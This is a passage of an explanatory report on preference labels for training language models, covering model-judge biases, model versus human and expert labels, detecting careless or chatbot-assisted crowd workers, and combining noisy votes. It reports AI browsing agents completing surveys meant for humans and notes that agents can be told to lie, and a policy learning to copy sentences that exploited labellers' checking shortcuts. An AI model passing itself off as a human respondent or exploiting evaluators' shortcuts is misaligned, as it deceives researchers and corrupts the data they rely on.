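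The last step is included because models tend to favour an answer for its position. The largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so on 56%, nearly always picking the second. Newer models still have this bias. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a test using AI-written research proposals, ten models gave the same verdict in both orders on 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, and the older GPT-4o did so on 45.0%.

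Averaging a model's labels over both orders of a pair corrects which answer wins better than it corrects the margin. Suppose a model would give answer A a 73% chance of being better if it had no bias, but it strongly favours whichever answer comes first. It might give A 95% when A comes first and 27% when A comes second, which average to 61%. A still wins, but by a smaller margin than it would without the bias.

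The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether documents were relevant to a search. They tried 32 prompts and compared the results with labels from the trained assessors who had written the searches. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to imitate several judges lowered kappa by 0.13. They then reworded the best prompt 42 times without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some versions did better.

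A developer has to test prompts against human labels. The results carry over well to new documents. In 1,000 trials, Thomas and colleagues picked the rewording of their prompt that did best on half of their documents and tested it on the other half. The chosen rewording beat the original prompt in 989 of the trials.

### Training on each kind of label

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained one copy of a small chatbot on labels from crowd workers and another on labels from GPT-4. The 16 workers had passed a screening test and earned a median of $21 an hour. People compared the chatbot's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They preferred the chatbot's 44% of the time before this training, 50% after training on GPT-4's labels and 55% after training on the workers' labels.

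With 805 test questions, a five-point gap is about as large as chance would plausibly produce. The judges also came from the same pool as the labellers, which favoured the chatbot trained on their labels. Still, that chatbot scored higher even though the workers' labels were much noisier. One worker's label differed from a majority of three on about 35% of pairs, compared with 10% for repeated GPT-4 labels. If the gap is real, GPT-4's consistent differences from the workers did more harm than the workers' inconsistency, which fits Lambert's rule that human labels have more noise and model labels more bias.

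A panel of 13 simulated labellers, made from several models and prompts, cost $12 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for the workers. The panel matched the majority vote of three workers 65% of the time, and another worker matched that vote 66% of the time.

Lee and colleagues trained policies on three tasks, using either labels from PaLM 2 or the existing human labels. People judged the results:

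| Result | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting policy | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting policy | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (64% for the starting policy) | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. On summaries, the model matched the human labels 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (73–77%). This comparison probably favours the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident.

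Agreement with human labels was again a poor predictor of how well training would go. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on human labels predicted new human labels better than the one trained on model labels, by 2 to 8 percentage points. But the policies trained on model labels did as well as those trained on human labels on two tasks and better on the third.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a model's label for a summary cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including the second pass, and that a human label cost at least ten times as much. Reading the prompt accounted for 87% of the model's cost, and writing the explanation accounted for the rest. Models, like people, therefore cost more to use on long documents.

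### Whose labels are the standard?

If crowd labels are the standard for judging a model, nobody can show that the model is better than the crowd, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake. The worse of two models can even score higher.

Suppose crowd workers label 100 pairs. On 80 of them, each worker has an 80% chance of choosing the better answer. On the other 20, the worse answer reads better, and only 30% of workers choose the better one. A model that is always right will agree with a randomly chosen worker 70% of the time. A model that always gives the popular answer will agree 78% of the time, although it is wrong on 20 pairs. Two workers will agree only 66% of the time, so if agreement with workers is the measure, both models would appear better than a human, and the model that shares the crowd's mistakes would appear better than the one that is always right.

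How well a model agrees with people can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used SummEval, a collection of summaries that experts and crowd workers had scored separately. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's, so a developer with only the crowd's scores would have rejected a useful labeller. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did, so the low correlation was not due to a flaw in the model. The experts' scores distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowd's scores depended mainly on which article was being summarised.

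*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar split with two other models. On consistency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Gemma 3, one of the models, reached 0.65. Fluency was an exception, because the crowd and both models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

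In Jha's study of chatbot answers, described earlier, three models agreed more with the crowd than with experts. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that agrees with experts on one task will do so on another.

The best standard is often the person the system is meant to serve. For Microsoft's search engine, Bing, Thomas and colleagues used ratings from people who had just done the search and knew what they were looking for. They turned these ratings into about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results, then tested four kinds of labeller:

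| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

In this case the model did better than people. Retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels, with nothing else changed, improved results by about as much as six months of ordinary work. The labels were relevance ratings rather than direct comparisons, and Microsoft published only relative accuracy. This is still strong evidence that a model can replace nonexperts who are guessing what somebody else wants.

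### How current models compare with experts

Researchers now more often test models against specialists. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. *MKA* (2026) graded professional tasks against individual requirements that the work either met or failed. In the earlier GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to compare whole pieces of office work.

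| Source | Measure | Model with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement on the better piece of work | 66% | 71% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Agreement on the better report | 68% | 58% |
| *InsightPro* | Correlation of scores | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *MKA* | Agreement on each requirement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

*InsightPro* used GPT-6 Astra, which matched the experts on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least with one another. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, down to 0.43. The result for research reports is less certain, because with only ten pairs the model's true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

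*MKA* reports the highest agreement between a model and experts in the table, 96.2%, but also shows the clearest gap between that agreement and agreement among experts. The model disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of requirements, 19 times the 0.2% on which two experts disagreed. Most of these requirements concerned facts, numbers and structure, which leave people little to disagree about. On research ideas, a model can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other, partly because the experts disagree so much.

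Medical answers remain difficult for language models to label. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave language models the same pairs of answers that medical specialists had compared. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which AI tool was best, but not on how to rank the rest. The correlation with the specialists' ranking was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models also reported larger differences between the tools than the specialists did.

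### Why extra models add so little

The clinical researchers also tried a panel of language models, and its correlation with the specialists fell to −0.067. Adding crowd workers usually helps because they make different mistakes from one another, while models tend to make the same ones.

If $k$ labellers are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores removes as much noise as averaging this many independent labellers:

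$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Fifteen workers whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 are about as informative as nine independent workers. If the errors of fifteen models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are less informative than two independent ones, and adding more models with equally correlated errors won't change that.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example with right and wrong answers. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting couldn't identify which one. (Weaker models could also outvote the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole loss.)

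Using a different kind of model may not prevent labelling errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper type of automatic judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper counted disagreements with human ratings as errors, so some may reflect unwritten rules that the raters followed but no model was given.

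Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help either. When Lee and colleagues had a model generate several explanations for each pair and averaged its verdicts, its agreement with human labels fell.

Shared errors also lead models to score related models too highly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In training, a labeller from the same family as the policy is likely to miss the policy's mistakes, but its labels can still be useful. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the policy started as an identical copy of the model that scored its replies during training, and people preferred the trained policy's replies to the original's 66% of the time.

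Model labellers' preference for long answers is a weaker argument against using them, because people share it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the average summary grew from 132 characters to 164 after training on model labels and to 161 after training on human labels. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates of both trained models by 12 percentage points. Dubois and colleagues also found that both crowd workers and simulated labellers preferred longer answers.

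### Sending only some pairs to people

If models fail on particular kinds of pair, a developer can save money by finding those pairs and paying people to label only them. Lee and colleagues added model labels to a full set of human labels and got no improvement, so simply mixing the two kinds of label isn't enough.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started with GPT-4o's labels for every pair and trained a reward model on them. The reward model learned the patterns that most of the labels shared, so pairs that didn't fit those patterns were more likely to have a wrong label. The researchers ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's choice, then treated them differently:

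- Where it agreed strongly, they kept the label.
- Where it strongly disagreed, they reversed the label without asking anyone.
- They sent people pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones.

They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most trusted model labels, counting each human label several times so that the model labels didn't outweigh them. After up to five rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabelled the whole dataset, of which people had labelled only 6–7%.

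Policies trained on the resulting labels did better than policies trained on human labels alone:

| Labels used for training | Chat replies: wins against the starting policy | Summaries: wins against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

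Choosing the right pairs for humans to label mattered, since the same number of human labels helped much less when the pairs were picked at random. Repeating the process with no human labels left accuracy at about 75%, where it had started.

The claim to beat full human labelling is less secure. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the winners, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences. The human labels used for comparison also look unusually consistent. Xu and colleagues' reward model for chat replies matched 91.8% of the test labels, while Lee and colleagues reached only 72–76% with labels from the same public dataset. Routing may save less when the human labels are as inconsistent as crowd labels usually are.

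If a model labels every pair at a cost of $c_m$ and people label a share $s$ at a cost of $c_h$, the average cost per pair is

$$c = c_m + s\,c_h$$

At AlpacaFarm's prices, a label costs 1.2 cents from a model and 30 cents from a person. Having the model label every pair and sending the doubtful 7% to people costs an average of 3.3 cents a pair, 89% less than using people for every pair. The doubtful pairs probably take people longer, but if they cost twice as much to label, the saving is still 82%.

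*Skywork-Reward-V2* used even fewer human labels relative to the size of its dataset. Where its reward model made mistakes on human-labelled pairs, language models labelled similar pairs, with relevant human labels in the prompt as examples. The human labels guided the selection of 26 million pairs and, by the weekly figures given earlier, numbered less than 0.5% of that total.

In a test of one round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with prompts without them.

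A second test suggests that much of the human advantage came from the help people had in checking the answers. Their labels improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and language models.

Disagreement between models can also help choose which pairs people should label. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had language models vote three times on pairs of grammar corrections, and four people check 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, unanimous model labels matched it 77.4% of the time, and split labels matched it 57.9% of the time. Sending people only the split pairs would therefore miss some errors, since more than a fifth of the unanimous labels differed from the consensus. People also agreed less with each other on the split pairs, so one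 person's label may not be enough for those.

### What human labels are still for

One argument for keeping human labels is that an accurate model may still represent some people badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a model predict the preferences of many simulated users from their profiles. They then used three larger models to estimate where the predictions were worst, and used a limited number of true labels there.

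Their method can give priority to a group the developer chooses and to anyone whose preferences the model predicts badly. Under their main fairness setting, correcting a prediction for someone with a quality score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equal correction for someone with a score of 0.9. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policy closed 75–86% of the gap between training on only model labels and training on only true ones. The preferences were synthetic, though, and real people would give less consistent answers.

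The usual reply is that human labels don't necessarily represent anyone's preferences either. Ghafouri and colleagues make this argument about every method that treats human judgement as the truth, including tests of model labels. At Bing, crowd workers were also worse than GPT-4 at predicting what searchers wanted. But a model's labels are no better evidence of the preferences of people nobody has asked. Wu's experiment showed that workers overlook swapped choices. Wu also found that language models relied on superficial cues, and warns against treating them as a simple replacement for workers. When a group's decision counts because of who its members are, as in the role Coyne calls authority, a prediction of that decision doesn't have the same standing.

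People are also needed to notice when a model's labels drift. Bing has its model repeatedly label a fixed set of searches, and any change in the labels is a warning. Trained assessors also relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week. Large changes in how often the model and the assessors disagree are rare, and investigators who look into them side with the model as often as with the assessors. This monitoring needs far fewer labels than training does, but it needs careful people, because a similar model could miss the same mistake.

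A new kind of task needs some human labels before anyone can trust a model to label it. About 400 pairs are enough to measure an agreement rate to within five percentage points. At AlpacaFarm's 30 cents a label, that costs $120. At the $86 that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated for a professional's first review of a task, it costs $34,400, and more if several experts judge each pair. The test also has to get harder as models improve. Thomas and colleagues' models did so well on the existing human labels that the team had to collect new ones, with finer distinctions, to tell a good prompt from a better one.

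## How are careless work, shortcuts and automated answers detected?

Developers look for careless labellers mainly by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and dropping people who get too many wrong. This catches random clicking fairly well but misses a shortcut that most workers share. It also works poorly against workers who hand the job to a language model, because models are good at test questions.

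### Screening and worked examples

The cheapest control is to require a minimum approval rate, which crowdsourcing platforms calculate from how often requesters have approved a worker's past work. But workers with high approval rates can still submit automated answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and admitted only people with approval rates above 98%. By their measures, 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to write answers.

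A paid trial gives the developer better evidence of who does good work. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only the people who did it well.

Worked examples help workers who pass screening to label more accurately. Yuan and colleagues, who built the Uni-RLHF dataset, tested this on a driving task. Experts labelled 300 clips, and crowd workers then labelled 100 clips at a time under three conditions: with the task description alone, with the description and five worked examples, or with both of these and the project's filter for inaccurate labels. Each addition improved accuracy significantly, and with all three the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time.

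Removing workers who disagree with experts will naturally raise agreement with experts, and this was only one task. On two sets of robot clips from the same project, the crowd's labels matched the known reward on only 64% and 73% of pairs. The researchers also read labels as they came in and rewrote the task description to address common problems, which helps both the remaining workers and the developer.

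### What four gold questions can catch

Four of the 12 questions in GEAR's test, described earlier, were gold. Balsells and colleagues allowed each worker one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on those four, and dropped 12 of 78 workers.

A worker who clicks at random between two options has a 31% chance of getting at least three of the four questions right. A random clicker who also answers "I don't know" once has a 50% chance of passing, because the rule allows that answer as well as one mistake. If all 12 rejected workers were random clickers who never answered "I don't know", there were probably about 17 such workers originally, and about five remained among the 66 accepted workers. Roughly 4% of the accepted labels would then be wrong for this reason, which many training methods can tolerate.

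A longer test removes more of the random clickers. These are the chances of passing if workers never answer "I don't know":

| Worker | Four gold questions, at most one wrong | Twelve gold questions, at most three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 31% | 7% |
| Right 80% of the time | 82% | 79% |
| Right 90% of the time | 95% | 97% |

A careful worker who is right 80% of the time is no more likely to pass the longer test, and on a hard task, 80% accuracy may be the best anyone can achieve.

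GEAR's four gold questions came from a separate control task, so a worker who noticed the difference could have answered those carefully and rushed the other eight.

Developers can check a worker's consistency by repeating an item, even if they don't know the correct answer. If they swap the two outputs the second time, a worker who always clicks on the left will contradict the earlier answer. A worker who relies on a language model will probably pass, because models usually give the same answer again.

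### Response times and running estimates

An answer that arrives before anyone could have read the question suggests careless or automated work. Careless answers are hard to identify by speed with Atari clips, because honest workers take only 3–5 seconds to judge them.

Speed is also a poor way to find people who use chatbots. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using them took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Using a chatbot can add time because workers have to switch to it, wait for an answer and paste it. Some researchers nevertheless treat fast work as a sign of chatbot use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowd workers to collect written answers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models,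 and 28 of those named unusually fast work as a sign.

A running estimate of each worker's accuracy uses gold questions throughout the job. Ziegler and colleagues describe how Scale AI, which supplied their labellers, did this:

1. A few trusted labellers learned the task from written instructions and 50 to 100 comparisons that the researchers had answered.
2. They labelled a large pool of texts, and Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed as gold questions.
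3. Freelancers received these mixed in with real questions. Scale updated its estimate of each person's accuracy, and used its confidence in that person to help decide how often to send more gold questions.
4. Scale removed freelancers who did badly. (A developer can also keep such people and give their answers less weight.)

All the gold questions used text from the original language model. As training changed the policy, the real questions began to look different, so an observant freelancer could have spotted the tests. Removal also often came too late because the project collected labels continuously.

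An earlier version asked for scores from 1 to 10, which were easier to fake. If most good answers are 7 or 8, someone who types 7 every time can look accurate.

### The copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. This worried the researchers, who found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers also preferred the output of a much simpler method, which copied the first three sentences of the text, to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

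Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries.

That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to what people had written. The researchers attribute this preference to the shortcut described earlier, checking for copied sentences. A labeller who finds the same sentence in the article can move on, while checking a paraphrase requires reading and understanding the article. This explanation is an inference from the results, but it fits them well.

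Gold questions would probably miss this shortcut. If the trusted labellers used it too, the gold answers already favoured copying. Even if they didn't, the copied summary was usually the accurate one, so the shortcut gave the right answer on most gold questions. Majority votes don't help either, since a majority of three labellers had already decided each comparison with human summaries. A worker who looks for copied sentences will also pass a repeated-item test, because the same sentences appear both times.

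Gold questions can catch a shortcut if the developer designs them so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, for example by pairing an accurate paraphrase with copied sentences that miss the point. But the developer has to suspect the shortcut first. A more general check is to look for odd patterns in the policy's output, as the researchers eventually did.

Labellers can also notice developers' mistakes. In another run, a coding error reversed the reward. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line.

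### Workers who use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made the first estimate of language model use among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a program that recognised synthetic text to estimate that 33–46% had used a language model. Their later article, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, warns that such use can make workers' answers more alike. Asking workers not to use language models only partly prevents it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites the group's finding that up to 24% still did.

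For their figures from July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, people who pasted something into every written answer, and people who admitted using AI. They couldn't confirm any individual case, and the 84% for Mechanical Turk may include other kinds of bad work. About 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk, but none on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of coordination.

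They also tried several countermeasures:

- Asking Prolific participants not to use AI reduced suspected use from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model. Another problem replaced it, as 29% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.
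- Odd open questions worked quite well. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Suspected users also tended to call a red ball a "sphere", while others said "round" or "circle".

Most of this evidence depends on writing, but a preference label is only a click. A worker can take a screenshot of two answers, ask a chatbot which is better and click on its choice without pasting anything. Asking for a written reason would provide some of this evidence, but it would take workers longer.

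Many workers who use chatbots may not use them for multiple-choice questions. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots tested got it right. The researchers think some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, carelessness may harm preference labels more than chatbots do.

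### Bots and browsing agents

A browsing agent can open the page and do the whole job itself. Estimates of how many do so differ widely.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in early 2026. It detected automated answers in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Most of these answers appeared to come from scripted bots and were of poor quality. Language-model agents did as well as people or better on nearly every measure of quality.

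Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector caught all 125 automated surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human ones. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that agents could pass as survey participants, objected that outsiders can't check the detector and that Prolific has money at stake.

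*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found that 6% to 41% of online participants failed them, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures could be careless humans, since people may be less attentive at home than with a researcher in the room. The Prolific detector can instead miss automated answers, because it checks for automated browsing and can pass a person who asks a chatbot for every answer.

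Video questions currently separate people from agents fairly well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites Celebi and colleagues' finding that 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements in the browser also reliably separated seven browsing agents from people.

Some agents refuse the work. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Gemini's agent declined the survey in all 90 attempts. Claude's agent completed the survey in 35 of 60 attempts when the page made no special request, and in none of 30 when the page included a request for a human's own answers. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 with the same request, but each time it ticked a box saying it couldn't promise to avoid AI. Including such a request on a labelling page can therefore discourage some agents. Agents change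 quickly, though, and a determined worker can instruct them to lie.

For now, careless people seem to be a bigger problem than agents. In the Prolific-funded study, differences in the quality of people's work between types of platform had several times the effect of agents or chatbot help. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes separate studies from 2018 to 2023, in which the Mechanical Turk accounts with poor records probably belonged to people.

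Cheaper workers can cost more per good respondent. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) puts the cost of one good respondent at $8.26 on platforms that recruit their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other people's. Bradley runs Prolific, which recruits its own participants, so this comparison also comes from an interested party.

### What a "human" label now means

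*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that careful, coherent answers are no longer a reliable sign of good human data. If a worker clicks on whatever a chatbot recommends, the buyer pays human rates for the chatbot's labels. Five such workers who use the same chatbot provide little more information than one, even though their high agreement makes the labels look more reliable.

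Workers who copy a model's answers also make tests of model labels less reliable. Suppose a model agrees with genuine workers 65% of the time and with workers who copy a similar model 90% of the time. If a third of the workers copy, the measured agreement is 73%, and the developer will trust the model too much.

Workers with multiple accounts cause a similar problem without any AI. If one person votes from three accounts, majority voting will count that person's opinion as a consensus.

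Help from a model isn't always bad. When *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s trained annotators could use search engines and language models to check facts, their labels became more useful. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is true may welcome that kind of help. One who wants to know what people like, or who has promised a group of people a say, needs their own choices. In either case the developer has to know what help the labeller had. (Nine of the 155 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey about this problem said they had used AI to fill in part of it.)

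### Paying for careful work

Guessing may be profitable even when failed work goes unpaid. At GEAR's $0.50 a job, a careful worker who takes two minutes and is right 90% of the time can expect about $14 an hour after occasional rejections. If someone can click through at random in 20 seconds and has a 31% chance of passing, they can expect $28 an hour. With eight gold questions and at most two mistakes allowed, guessing would earn about $13, slightly less than careful work, but only four of the 12 questions would be left to collect new labels. Rejections also damage a worker's record, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

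A bonus rewards careful work without taking the basic wage from people who make mistakes. *Generative Gap Filling* paid about $12 an hour and raffled two $100 gift cards among participants who answered correctly. *MRMR* adjusted pay by about 10% based on the quality of the work.

Most preference questions have no official answer, so a developer has to base the bonus on gold questions or on agreement with other workers. Paying for agreement encourages workers to guess what others will choose, and it would have rewarded the labellers who looked for copied sentences.

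### Inferring whether unpaid users are paying attention

Chatbots sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and the company can't check their care by inserting gold questions, which have known correct answers, into their conversations.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one better than the other. An attentive user should pick the better model's answers more often. They describe the chance of doing so as

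$$P(\text{picks the better model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often fully attentive users prefer the better model and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the better model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. An algorithm first estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses that and each person's choices to estimate $\eta$.

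In tests with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, Cai and Li kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. A policy trained on their labels beat its starting version 1 to 6 percentage points more often than a policy trained on everyone's labels. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real users may not. The main version of the method assumes $\mu$ is the same for everyone. A user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look like a random clicker, and the filter would discard their labels.

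### Honest workers who fail the tests

Careful paid workers can also fail gold questions that involve taste. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, two authors agreed on the happiest continuation only 62% of the time. At that rate, if one had taken a four-question test marked with the other's answers, with one mistake allowed, the chance of passing would have been 51%. Scale's practice of using only questions on which several trusted labellers agreed is fairer, because it tests attention more than taste.

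When cheating is rare, most of the workers flagged by a test for AI can be innocent. Suppose 1% of 1,000 workers are AI agents, and a test flags all of them but also flags 2.4% of the humans. It will flag ten agents and about 24 humans.

Researchers often act on weaker evidence than that. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 respondents had noticed language-model answers, and 28 of them relied partly on a writing style that seemed like AI. Seventeen rejected work, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of any suspicions. Leaving out a doubtful label costs a developer a few cents, but a rejection stays on the worker's record and can exclude them from jobs that require a good record, as GEAR's did.

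## How can many unreliable labels be combined into one training signal?

The simplest way is to have several people label each pair and take the majority vote. But when new pairs are easy to get, a developer usually learns more by buying one label for each of many pairs, because the mistakes tend to average out when the reward model is trained on them. Estimating each worker's reliability can help further, especially when workers differ a lot, but no way of combining labels corrects a mistake that most workers share.

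### What extra votes buy

Suppose each worker picks the better output 70% of the time, and workers make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right when all three workers are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A majority vote of three workers raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Five workers raise it to 83.7% and seven to 87.4%, so each additional pair of workers helps less. A developer can reach the same 78.4% more cheaply by asking a third worker only when the first two disagree. That happens 42% of the time, so each comparison needs an average of 2.42 votes instead of three.

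Label accuracy also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates the share of correct labels from the labeller's sensitivity to differences in quality and the spread of quality among the answers. In its example, doubling either one raises accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%. A majority vote of three independent labels, each 67.5% accurate, would reach only 75%. Comparing more varied answers can therefore improve accuracy more than paying three people to compare similar ones.

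### More votes or more pairs?

A label that is right with probability $q$ carries this many bits of information about which output is better:

$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A single label with 70% accuracy provides about 0.12 bits of information, where one bit would settle which option in a pair is better. The majority vote of three such labels on the same pair provides about 0.25 bits. Three labels on three new pairs, one each, provide 0.36 bits in total.

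Part of the loss comes from throwing away the vote count. In this example, a 3–0 vote is right 93% of the time and a 2–1 vote is right only 70% of the time. Keeping the count raises the information from 0.25 to 0.31 bits, which is still less than three fresh pairs provide.

Labeling new pairs gives more information than collecting repeated votes on the same pair at any level of worker accuracy, but the gap is smaller when workers are less accurate. A majority vote of three labels on one pair carries 44% as much information as single labels on three different pairs when workers are right 95% of the time, and 75% as much when they are right 55% of the time.

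If workers are 70% accurate, taking the majority of three votes on each pair is better value than labelling more pairs once each when making a new pair costs more than about 85% of the price of one label. New pairs rarely cost that much when they come from recorded clips, since 100 clips make 4,950 pairs. Repeated votes are also worthwhile when each answer has to be right, as in a test set or a bank of gold questions.

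Whether to label each example once or several times also depends on the training method. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, describe earlier research which found that repeated labels help when worker quality falls below a threshold. Their own method estimates each worker's quality during training. They show mathematically that, with this method, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when worker quality is above a threshold, and their image classification experiments support this. They assume that unlabelled examples cost almost nothing.

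Adding more pairs doesn't help if their labels are bad enough. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set gave almost no improvement. After curation, 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the full mixture, were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The arithmetic above assumes that errors are independent, and the faults in the uncurated pairs probably were not.

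### Spending on both cheap and accurate labels

A developer can also buy a few expensive labels and many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this on questions with two possible answers. The cheap labels came from a small language model and cost a tenth as much as accurate ones. A larger model trained on the cheap labels first and the accurate ones second. The table gives budgets in multiples of the price of one accurate label:

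| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

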